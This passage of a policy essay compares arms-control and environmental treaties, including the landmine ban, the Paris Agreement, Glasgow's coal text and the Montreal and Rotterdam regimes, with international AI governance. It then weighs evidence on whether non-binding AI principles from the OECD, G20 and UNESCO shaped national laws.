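The Ottawa treaty also shows that a deep commitment doesn't always need inspectors. It required armies to destroy weapons they already had, and most members complied. Mines stay in the ground and injure people, so journalists and aid workers can often find evidence of their use. During the negotiations, the ICRC urged governments not to let the dispute over verification delay the ban, because armies had largely respected earlier bans that had no verification. This reasoning works poorly when a weapon is both valuable and easy to hide, which is when verification is most necessary. For example,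 a government can develop biological weapons for years without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

Training one of the most capable AI models takes a very large data centre, and outsiders can see its construction and estimate its electricity use. Limits on the largest training runs might therefore be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. Checking how an army uses a finished model is much harder. A drone that needs its operator's permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out that a country could pass an inspection and then change the software. Preventing this would require access to code that armies and companies keep secret, much like the business information that Mahley wanted to protect in 2001.

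### Is the laser ban a model for AI?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the blinding lasers protocol. In a 2014 memo, Stop Killer Robots stressed the role of the Martens clause, a passage in several treaties that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" even where no specific ban exists. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the protocol shows governments can ban a weapon before armies deploy it and still keep useful applications of the same technology.

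The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof rejected the comparison that year. She argued that blinding lasers were easy to give up because they offered armies little that other weapons didn't, and that the ban was clear and narrow. Autonomous weapons are a broad category with large military advantages, and some were already in service. Her objection has become more convincing as armies have come to rely on drones that can continue an attack after losing contact with their operators.

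The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons resembles the laser ban more closely. It is narrow enough to leave armies free to use AI for almost everything else, and no nuclear power has publicly argued for letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But it would be much harder to verify, because it concerns some of the most secret systems a government has.

### Could a smaller group do the same for AI?

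The Ottawa group could achieve a lot without the major military powers because its members had millions of mines to destroy, and many had mined land to clear. A similar group on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would have much less to give up. Members could set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the EU does, but they could not stop a model's development elsewhere.

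In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, and most other countries later joined. The United States and China could do the same for AI, but if they could agree only on a version without verification, other countries would have to decide, as Britain did, whether to accept it.

Autonomous weapons are closer to landmines. Many countries can build armed drones, and software is even easier to copy than a crude mine. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* explains that because anyone could make mines, campaigners focused on stigmatising their use. A treaty among willing states could likewise stigmatise weapons that target people without human control. But the five countries that left the landmine treaty would have little reason to join such a treaty while Russia stayed out, and other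 governments that fear a stronger neighbour might reason the same way.

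## What environmental agreements show about weakened commitments

Most AI agreements are too new for anyone to know whether their weakest clauses will stay weak. Governments have negotiated environmental agreements since the 1970s, often from drafts that outsiders could read. A few that began with hardly any obligations now bind almost every country, while others are no stronger than when governments adopted them.

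### The forest treaty that became a statement of principles

In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush proposed a forest treaty to the other G7 leaders. In a fact sheet, the White House (1990) compared it to the "highly successful" Vienna Convention on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The leaders said they were ready to begin talks on "a global forest convention or agreement". They wanted a result by 1992, when governments would meet at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

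Malaysia and India led the opposition. According to Humphreys (1994), countries with tropical forests tried to trade some conservation for money and technology. India Environment Portal's *Forests of global contention* (1992), an account sympathetic to India, reports that a preparatory meeting in March 1991 ruled out a treaty and settled for principles. The draft that went to Rio, the United Nations' *Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles for a global consensus* (1992), is labelled non-binding in its title. The largest loss, the option of a binding treaty, therefore came more than a year before the summit.

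Governments still disagreed about whether to promise a treaty later. India Environment Portal's *The offending paragraph.... and how it got modified* (1992) reproduces three versions of the relevant sentence from Agenda 21, the summit's action plan.

| Stage | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Draft sent to Rio, in brackets | "Negotiate an appropriate legal instrument" |
| German compromise, 11 June | Consider the need for arrangements, "including appropriate legal instruments" |
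| Adopted text | Consider the need for "all kinds of appropriate internationally agreed arrangements" |

A treaty is one kind of arrangement, so a treaty remained open for discussion, but no government had to start negotiating one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 1992* (1992) points out that delegates from Malaysia and its allies could tell their governments they had resisted a treaty, while those from industrialised countries could report a small step towards one.

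India argued that its people depended on forests for food, fodder and firewood and that a treaty would erode its sovereignty. Malaysia accused rich countries of diverting attention from the damage they had done themselves. Many developing countries distrusted even the non-binding principles, because donors might later turn them into conditions for aid or trade. Their resistance fits Fearon's argument about wording that states expect to last.

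Refusing a deal would have hurt the treaty's supporters more than its opponents. European ministers said that voters and campaigners at home would consider the summit a failure if it did not open the way to a treaty, whereas India and Malaysia could accept having no text on forests. The European Community tried to make opposition harder by linking the forest treaty to one on desertification, which African countries wanted, but it backed down after an uproar. Opponents also wanted to settle the matter before heads of government arrived because they feared that their own leaders might give in under direct pressure. Ministers and officials from 18 countries finished negotiating at about 3 a.m. on 12 June.

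The states later changed what they would accept. At a 1997 UN special session, Malaysia and Indonesia wanted a forest treaty and the United States was not keen, according to Down To Earth's *High drama*. There is still no global forest treaty.

### "Shall" and "should" in the Paris Agreement

Article 4.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement covers national emissions targets. In the final text that France circulated on the last day of the talks, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by adopting targets that cover their whole economies. The American delegation noticed the "shall" that afternoon and demanded that it be changed to "should".

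"Shall" would have created a legal duty, which the Obama administration did not think it could get through Congress. Balkinization (2015) explains that "should" allowed the president to join on his own authority. Secretary of State John Kerry told the hosts that the United States would not support the agreement unless the word changed. Other governments therefore had to accept the weaker wording or proceed without the world's second-largest emitter.

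India and others also wanted late changes, and reopening the text for one country might have reopened it for all. France presented "shall" as a typing mistake, which let it change one word without inviting further amendments. Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement* quotes the Democratic Republic of Congo's lead envoy, Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, as replying that "nobody's buying that".

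The mistake may have been genuine. Balkinization describes the sentence as reverting to "should", which implies that an earlier draft had used the word. Negotiators kept the commitment as it stood in that draft but weakened it relative to the last text before adoption. Third World Network quotes a negotiator for a group of developing countries who said they had agreed to the paragraph with "shall" and were shocked by the American objection.

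President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in August 2016 without submitting it to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate approval might not have prevented these withdrawals, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate had approved.

The change also turned out to matter less than it seemed to in 2015. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a non-binding opinion on states' climate duties at the General Assembly's request. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) concludes that governments do not have full discretion over their targets. Another sentence in Article 4 provides that each target "will" reflect a country's "highest possible ambition". The judges read "will"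 as setting a standard countries must meet, so a developed country cannot defend a weak target merely by pointing to "should".

### Coal at Glasgow

At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, negotiators weakened a sentence on fossil fuels twice. The first change narrowed the commitment at least as much as the second, which became famous.

| Stage | Coal | Fossil fuel subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | Accelerate "phasing out" | Accelerate "phasing out" |
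| Later draft | Accelerate the "phase out" of "unabated" coal power | Phase out "inefficient" subsidies |
| Adopted text | Accelerate the "phase-down" of unabated coal power | Phase out inefficient subsidies |

"Unabated" coal power comes from plants that do not capture their carbon emissions. Few plants capture them, so the word exempted little in 2021, but it gave governments a reason to keep coal plants that later added capture equipment. "Inefficient" was a larger loophole because the text does not define it, so a government can call its own subsidies efficient.

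India proposed the weaker term "phase-down" for coal in the closing session of COP26. Coal supplied 71 percent of India's electricity and 65 percent of China's, according to S&P Global's *COP26* (2021). Gulf Times' *India's last-minute coal defence at COP26 hides role of China, US* reports that China had first asked for wording closer to its joint statement with the United States from earlier that week. India took most of the blame, although the United States had already accepted "phase down" in that statement.

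By then, rejecting the change would have put the whole package at risk, including finance for poorer countries and carbon trading rules that governments had failed for years to settle. The Marshall Islands, which rising seas are slowly submerging, accepted the change "with the greatest reluctance", according to DW's *COP26*.

Although the Glasgow sentence was weaker than its drafts, it was stronger than anything the same governments had agreed before. No previous COP summit had adopted a main text that mentioned coal or fossil fuels, according to Argus Media's *India, China win coal, fossil fuel changes in Cop text* (2021).

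### What happened to environmental liability

In Principle 13 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that states should write national laws on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. They also agreed that states should cooperate "in an expeditious and more determined manner" on international law for damage across borders. By writing "more determined", they acknowledged that they had done little about a similar promise made at Stockholm in 1972.

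The United States filed written reservations to several Rio principles. It rejected any reading of Principle 7, on countries' differing responsibilities, that would imply American liability. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not list Principle 13 among the principles with US reservations, although it deals with liability directly. The likely reason is that it only called on governments to develop law in future and did not make anyone liable.

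One of the few attempts to develop such law globally was a protocol to the Basel Convention, which regulates international trade in hazardous waste. Governments adopted the protocol in December 1999 after six years of talks. Under the protocol, the exporter who gives notice of a shipment would generally be liable for damage until the disposal company takes possession of the waste, and the disposal company would be liable after that.

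The protocol needs 20 ratifications to enter into force and has 12. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists 13 signatories, ten of them European, but only Colombia later ratified it. The other 11 parties, mostly African and Middle Eastern, joined without signing. No European government has ratified the protocol, so it lacks many of the exporting countries whose companies might have to pay.

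The Basel Convention's members did strengthen another commitment. In 1992 they asked industrialised countries to stop sending hazardous waste to developing countries for final disposal. In 1995 they turned this request into a binding amendment that also covered waste sent for recycling, and it entered into force in 2019, according to SPREP, a Pacific environmental organisation. EU law had already banned such exports for two decades, so ratifying the amendment required little of EU members. The liability protocol, by contrast, would have required new insurance and new claims procedures.

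At the Paris climate talks, small island states wanted an article on loss and damage, meaning harm from climate change that countries can't prevent or adapt to. They got Article 8, which encourages cooperation. The United States and other rich countries wanted protection from claims, and the decision adopting the agreement provides that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

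The 2025 opinion limits the effect of the exclusion. The judges agree that Article 8 creates no liability, but they find nothing in the climate treaties that displaces the general law on state responsibility. Several governments had protected themselves by declaring, when they joined, that this law would still apply. A country harmed by climate change can therefore claim compensation if it proves that another state broke an obligation and that the breach caused the damage. The causal link must be "sufficiently direct and certain", which the judges considered harder to prove for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible. A government may also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

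The reasoning suggests that an international text can omit liability without cancelling existing law, and the same would be true of the AI texts. But climate claims rest on binding treaties and a recognised duty to prevent serious environmental harm, whereas the AI principles are not binding. The opinion also concerns payments between states, so it would not help a patient claim money from a developer.

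### From the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

In 1985 governments could not agree on how to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed banning most aerosol uses, as several of them had already done. The European Community, which already capped production capacity, preferred a similar cap that would have left its factories room to grow.

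Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without limiting any chemical. It required them to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from damage to the ozone layer, and to cooperate on research. But they also passed a resolution to continue negotiating, aiming to adopt a protocol in 1987. Two months after the signing, British scientists reported severe seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica.

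| Year | Agreement | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and cooperation |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve use of five CFCs by about 1999; freeze three halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| 1990 | London changes | End CFC use by 2000; add more chemicals; create a fund |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End CFC use in developed countries by 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Reduce hydrofluorocarbons, CFC substitutes that warm the climate |

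The Montreal Protocol limited each country's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Its trade rules made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. For example, a member that produced 100 tonnes, imported 20 and exported 30, including 10 to non-members, now had an official consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 90. This gave exporters less reason to supply countries outside the agreement.

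Barrett's model has no penalty for staying out of an agreement. The trade rules added one, and it grew with each new member because outsiders had fewer countries to buy from and sell to. Non-members that could show they complied with the limits were exempt, so the penalty was for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to sign.

India and China at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they expected to need millions of refrigerators and had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol gave developing countries ten more years to comply, but no reliable funding. In London in 1990, members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if India and China joined. The G7 noted that summer that both countries had promised to review their position. China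 joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The 1987 text also let members tighten the limits without a new treaty. If they could not reach consensus, they could speed up cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided that majority accounted for at least half of all members' consumption. The change would bind every member after six months, without ratification. In practice, members have agreed on these adjustments by consensus, but a government that objected knew it could be outvoted. Adding new chemicals still required an amendment and ratification.

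Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-damaging chemicals it controls. The protocol's Kigali Amendment and the Glasgow coal text both use the term "phase-down", but only the amendment sets binding percentages and dates for each group of countries.

### How consent to chemical imports became binding

In the 1980s companies could often sell a pesticide abroad after their own government had banned it, including to countries with little ability to assess the danger. Under "prior informed consent", an importing country receives information about a hazardous chemical and decides whether to accept it, and exporting countries are supposed to respect the decision.

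Drafts of a pesticide code of conduct at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) included this rule, but governments adopted the code without it in 1985. They restored it in 1989 as a voluntary procedure, which the FAO ran with the UN's environment programme. Each participating government named an office to handle requests. The two agencies circulated the evidence on each chemical and published governments' import decisions.

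Agenda 21 raised the possibility of a binding version of the procedure in 1992. Governments negotiated one from 1996 to 1998 and adopted it as the Rotterdam Convention, which entered into force in 2004. In the meantime, they kept the voluntary procedure running. By the time they had to accept a legal duty, they knew how the procedure worked and roughly what it cost. The EU had made participation compulsory for its own exporters in 1992, so it had reason to want the same rule for their competitors.

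The procedure became binding, but adding a chemical to it became harder. Under the voluntary version, one country's ban could be enough to add a chemical. The convention generally requires notices from two regions, a review by experts and then consensus among the members. Russia, Kazakhstan and a few other governments have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block the listing of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos. Listing doesn't ban a chemical, since an importing country may still accept it.

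### Which of these conditions AI has

Governments started with weak texts on ozone, chemicals and forests, but only the ozone and chemicals agreements later became stronger. Willingness to start with a weak text therefore does not explain why those two did, and several other conditions helped.

| Condition | Ozone | Chemicals | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned next step | Protocol due in 1987 | Binding version proposed in 1992 | Weapons group to recommend a legal form in 2028 |
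| Something to measure | Tonnes produced and traded | Listed chemicals and import decisions | Computing power, but not how people use a model |
| Cost of staying out | Trade restrictions | Low | None under the international AI principles |
| Help for poorer countries | Dedicated fund | Some technical help | Request for voluntary financing options |
| Way to update the rules | Adjustments that bind all members | Consensus on new listings | OECD revisions that don't extend to the G20 |
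| Support from a major producer | United States | EU | United States resists binding rules |

AI governance has weaker versions of some of these conditions, but they are spread across different bodies. The OECD can revise its principles, the EU can keep a non-compliant model out of its market, and the UN has the widest membership. The Montreal Protocol combined all three in one agreement.

Some voluntary commitments can become binding with little money and few penalties. Those in the Rotterdam Convention did because they mainly required governments to exchange information and respect each other's decisions. AI incident reporting might become binding in the same way if governments first run a voluntary system that gives officials practice and produces comparable reports. A limit on training the most capable models would impose much larger costs, so it would probably need something closer to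 the ozone agreement's trade rules.

The proposed forest treaty had American support, a deadline and the ozone agreement as a precedent, but most of its new restrictions would have fallen on countries that had not asked for it. Just before the summit, Bush proposed doubling the world's forest aid to $2.7 billion and promised $150 million from the United States. The offer did not persuade India or Malaysia. Agreements on AI could meet the same resistance if poorer countries think the rules will restrict their access to the technology while leaving the leading developers ahead.

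A common objection is that the ozone problem was unusually easy, and that the protocol's design mattered less than how cheap the solution was. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. The United States also had good reason to act even if other countries did not, because it expected the benefits of fewer skin cancers to far exceed the cost.

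The objection is partly right, but substitutes for many uses of CFCs were not ready in 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and they would have cost more than CFCs. The prospect of binding limits created a market for substitutes, so the Montreal Protocol helped produce the ones that later made it easy to strengthen.

Frontier AI also has few producers, and rules could create demand for better safety testing or models that are easier to control. But a safer model replaces a dangerous one only if it does the same work at a similar cost, and a government seeking a military advantage may want the abilities that a limit would prohibit. Trade restrictions would also have to take effect before a developer publishes a model, because nobody can recall the copies.

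## What weak agreements change after they are adopted

The voluntary procedure for chemical imports changed how governments worked years before it became law. Supporters of the AI texts expect a similar effect, arguing that soft law gives governments shared definitions and expectations that legislators later borrow. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British-funded research programme, adds that non-binding agreements attract more members because breaking them carries no built-in penalty.

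Sceptics argue instead that, because weak agreements demand so little, a government can sign one, cite its signature when voters ask what it is doing about AI, and do nothing else. A weak text may also limit what countries later require. Dozens of governments have agreed that companies should explain AI decisions "where feasible and useful", so a company can tell a parliament that an unconditional duty would depart from the international standard. The United States wanted to use the G20's 2026 texts in roughly this way, to discourage other countries from creating AI regulators.

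OECD (2024), a report on how governments have applied the AI recommendation, cites Britain's 2023 white paper on AI as matching the principles. The white paper asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles without a new law, and Britain still has no dedicated AI law. Supporters can count this as influence, while sceptics can call it a substitute for legislation. But the EU and South Korea endorsed the same principles and later passed AI laws, so the OECD text did not stop governments that wanted binding rules and at most made Britain's choice easier to defend.

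### What governments told the OECD

The OECD report is the fullest official account of what countries did after 2019. It draws mainly on a database in which national officials enter their own countries' AI policies and are reminded to do so twice a year. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered to the recommendation. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD found "progress" on at least nine of its ten principles, and in its conclusions it named no country that fell short.

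These figures show that governments acted, but not that the recommendation caused them to. The OECD's examples of implementation include a 2016 French law on algorithms in government and Norway's 1967 Public Administration Act, so both countries were already doing part of what they promised in 2019. Other examples did not last, including Biden's order on AI and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act, which lapsed in Parliament in January 2025.

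The count also includes many initiatives that governments would want anyway, such as about 290 on research funding and 400 on computing power, data and other infrastructure. On human rights and fairness, the OECD found that countries had mainly issued guidelines, which, like the agreement itself, were non-binding and may not have resulted from it.

A separate questionnaire asked governments about the principles themselves. Most gave positive answers, but some found the principles hard to turn into practical measures, and several thought regulation would also be necessary. These criticisms are more informative than the praise, since officials had little reason to invent them. They also count against the ceiling argument, because these governments did not regard the principles as a reason to avoid regulating. However, few countries answered some of the questions: the chart of opportunities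 from advanced AI is based on 17 replies and the chart of risks on seven.

The report's best evidence is its examples of countries borrowing from the principles. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies drew on the principles, and Denmark and Ireland used them in guidelines for the public sector. Officials in these countries had at least read the text and found it useful.

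Adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each to the database, while the other 23 jurisdictions reported about seven each. Adherence could explain the gap, but so could wealth, since most adherents are rich countries with larger AI industries and more officials to fill in surveys.

### How outsiders score the G20's promises

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto independently grades how well members keep their promises, using public documents and news reports. Each member gets +1 for full compliance with a promise, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for none. The group converts the average score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). If every member complied only partly, the result would be 50 percent.

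| Summit | Promise | What earned full marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 2021 | Advance the G20 AI Principles | Strong action in five policy areas, some of it for small businesses | 73% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on AI governance | Any action on both, including old efforts | 100% |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | Work with digital platforms on transparency | Strong contributions at meetings with platforms and others | 79% |

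On the Rome promise, the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gave ten members full marks, nine partial marks and South Africa none. "Strong action" meant going beyond a declaration, for example with new spending or a change in the law. But all five policy areas came from the half of the AI Principles addressed to governments, and the analysts did not test the principles on human rights, transparency, safety or accountability. The full marks for China and the United States are therefore not evidence of how their developers treat users.

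The analysts also interpreted AI policy generously. Argentina earned full marks, and the earlier *2021 G20 Rome Summit Interim Compliance Report* by Dawe and colleagues lists among its qualifying actions a small satellite to bring internet access to farmers and a project to diagnose infectious diseases.

Two years later, *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members full marks for promoting "international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Argentina's record included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, and the General Assembly's consensus resolution of March 2024. The second promise was much easier to keep, so the rise from 73 to 100 percent does not mean governments had become more diligent.

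The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 promises, none of which was about AI. The closest was on digital platforms, and a government could earn full marks on it for taking part in meetings, even if no platform disclosed anything new.

Compliance scores for the G7 are similarly high but cover a small share of its promises. In *G7 France*, Scott reports average compliance of 83 percent by December 2025 for six technology promises from that year's summit. The leaders had made 70 such promises, about two-thirds of them on AI.

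### Why high compliance may mean little

Downs and colleagues argue that states comply with treaties because the treaties require little, and their argument also applies to these scores. At Rome, G20 leaders repeated their commitment to "supporting inclusive growth" and scored 95 percent. They also promised to end international public finance for new unabated coal power abroad by the end of 2021, and scored 33 percent. The coal promise named an action and a date, so outsiders could easily see who had broken it. It may still have changed more than the growth promise. Almost any economic policy can count as support for growth, but a government that cancelled even one power plant loan because of the coal promise would have given something up.

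Researchers then choose which promises to assess. Dawe and colleagues selected 21 of the 225 promises made at Rome, and their criteria included whether members could comply "to some degree within a year". That criterion is sensible for an annual report, but it favours promises that governments can keep quickly. For new promises, the analysts may also accept intended action as a sign of compliance.

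A high score on an AI promise can therefore mean that governments changed their behavior, that they were already doing what they promised, or that almost nothing could have counted as breaking the promise. The New Delhi score is high mostly for the last reason. A low score is also ambiguous, because a demanding promise may lead a few governments to change a great deal even if most members break it.

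### What UNESCO's assessments can show

When UNESCO adopted its recommendation in 2021, it said it would ask members to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. It also carries out "readiness assessments", which check whether a country has the laws, institutions and skills to govern AI. UNESCO prepares each one with the government concerned, and K4DD describes the reports as joint work with national bodies.

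Working with officials gives UNESCO information that an outsider would struggle to get, but it also makes a harsh verdict less likely. Readiness is also different from compliance, since a country could have a capable AI regulator and still use AI for mass surveillance, which the recommendation opposes. One assessment provides a baseline, and UNESCO would have to repeat it with the same questions to show any change. Even then, there are few non-members to compare because almost every country belongs to UNESCO. K4DD calls UNESCO the most influential organisation in the field partly because 193 states support its recommendation, but the number of supporters doesn't measure the recommendation's effect.

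UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation also analysed public disclosures and survey answers from 2,972 companies. Their main finding, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, is that AI is spreading through companies faster than governance and disclosure. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* says the problem is now implementation rather than awareness. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped principles alone would change corporate behaviour, but the study covers companies after UNESCO adopted its text, so it can't establish whether they would have done even less without it. The voluntary company reports under the Hiroshima framework have the same limitation.

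### How the OECD's definition became law

The clearest case of influence is the OECD's definition of an AI system. The US Congress used nearly the same words as the 2019 version in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. After the OECD revised the definition in November 2023, the EU and the Council of Europe used the new version in binding texts.

| Text | Objectives | Outputs include "content" | What the outputs influence |
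|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Human-defined | No | Real or virtual environments |
| US act, January 2021 | Human-defined | No | Real or virtual environments |
| European Commission's draft AI Act, April 2021 | Human-defined | Yes | Environments the system interacts with |
| OECD, November 2023 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Physical or virtual environments |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Physical or virtual environments |
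| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Physical or virtual environments |

The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because all three of the later texts describe a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", followed by the same four examples in the same order. According to the AI Act's recitals, its definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The OECD lists the United States and the United Nations among the definition's other users. The analysts who scored the G20's promises also used it, with the 2019 wording for Rome and the revised wording for New Delhi.

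Influence ran in both directions, however. The Commission's draft included "content" more than two years before the OECD did. The OECD also changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international processes. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD's revision, and 22 EU governments were also OECD members. The definition was therefore partly the joint work of governments negotiating several texts at once.

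The definition of AI in the Commission's draft relied on a list of techniques that included statistical methods, and critics feared that it would cover ordinary software. The adopted definition covers a program only if it infers how to produce its outputs. This helps determine which companies have duties under the Act and can face fines.

But a definition does not impose any duty on its own. EU legislators had already decided to regulate AI and would have needed some definition, and sharing one with other countries made trade easier and posed almost no political difficulty. The case supports the view that legislators take vocabulary from soft law, but it is much weaker evidence that soft law persuades them to legislate. The G20 left the definition out of its 2019 annex, yet the definition went on to have more legal effect than most of the clauses the G20 kept.

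### A plan with no result and a misleading resemblance

The Paris statement did not include the thresholds for severe risk that ministers planned at Seoul in 2024. The computing thresholds now in law did not come from that plan. EU negotiators had settled on theirs before the Seoul meeting, and California's had appeared in Biden's order of October 2023. The computing thresholds also determine only which developers have extra duties, not how much danger is too much.

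The Seoul ministers gave legislators nothing to copy because they had only an intention to produce something later, and the next host was not interested in finishing the work. The OECD, by contrast, had finished wording, a committee that could revise it, and staff who promoted it.

A law can also resemble an earlier recommendation without being influenced by it. UNESCO's recommendation of November 2021 opposes "social scoring", the rating of people according to their general behaviour, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of it. But the European Commission had proposed its ban on 21 April 2021, five days before UNESCO's members began negotiating the recommendation. If either side influenced the other, it is more likely that the EU influenced UNESCO.

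### What a study of 13 documents found

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) examined how international and EU bodies describe successful AI in 13 documents from 2018 to 2025. A legal researcher labelled the ideas in six of the documents by hand, and software grouped related sentences in all 13. The team then sorted the results into 157 concepts and ten themes.

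Researchers found a "regulatory turn" in the EU, where later documents focus less on ethics and accountability and more on compliance, risk management and enforcement. They also found that different bodies use terms such as "trustworthy AI" to express different values. In their account, the EU passed the binding AI Act because voluntary guidelines had limited practical effect.

The sample may exaggerate the turn towards regulation. Eight of the 13 documents come from EU bodies. The early ones are mostly ethics guidelines, and the later ones are the AI Act and guidance on following it, so a shift towards legal vocabulary was almost certain. Only one person labelled documents by hand, and the paper is inconsistent about which six that person read. The method description includes a UN report, but the results table has the Council of Europe's convention instead.

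The finding about shared terms is more useful because it weakens a common argument for soft law's influence. If two governments both promise trustworthy AI but mean different things by it, the repeated phrase doesn't show that either has adopted the other's policy. Golpayegani and colleagues studied only wording, so their results don't show whether any government or company changed its behavior.

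### How to separate influence from coincidence

A fair test of an agreement's effect would compare governments that signed it with similar governments that did not, before and after the signing. Suppose 60 percent of signatories already had the policy it calls for when they signed, and 80 percent have it three years later. Compliance is 80 percent, but the increase is 20 points. If the policy spread by 15 points among similar non-signatories over the same period, the agreement's apparent effect is five points. Even that may be too high, since governments tend to sign what they already plan to do.

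The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding dangerous AI systems offers a way to test this. Excluding France, Germany and Italy, which the AI Act covers, ten G20 countries had adhered to the OECD recommendation by the end of 2023 and six had not. All 16 had accepted the G20's 2019 principles, which lack the clause. Researchers could check which of these countries required an override mechanism before May 2024 and which add that requirement by 2029.

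Sixteen countries are too few for reliable statistics, and the two groups differ in wealth and politics. Researchers would therefore also need to trace the clause through government documents. If a ministry cites the OECD clause in a consultation, and the next draft of its law includes the unusual phrase "undesired behaviour", the OECD text probably influenced that law.

Similar records could test whether weak agreements limit how strict national laws become. Lobbyists' submissions to parliaments would show how often companies cite the OECD or G20 principles against a stricter bill, and successive drafts would show whether legislators then weakened it. A citation alone would prove little, because a government that has already decided to weaken a bill will look for a respectable reason.
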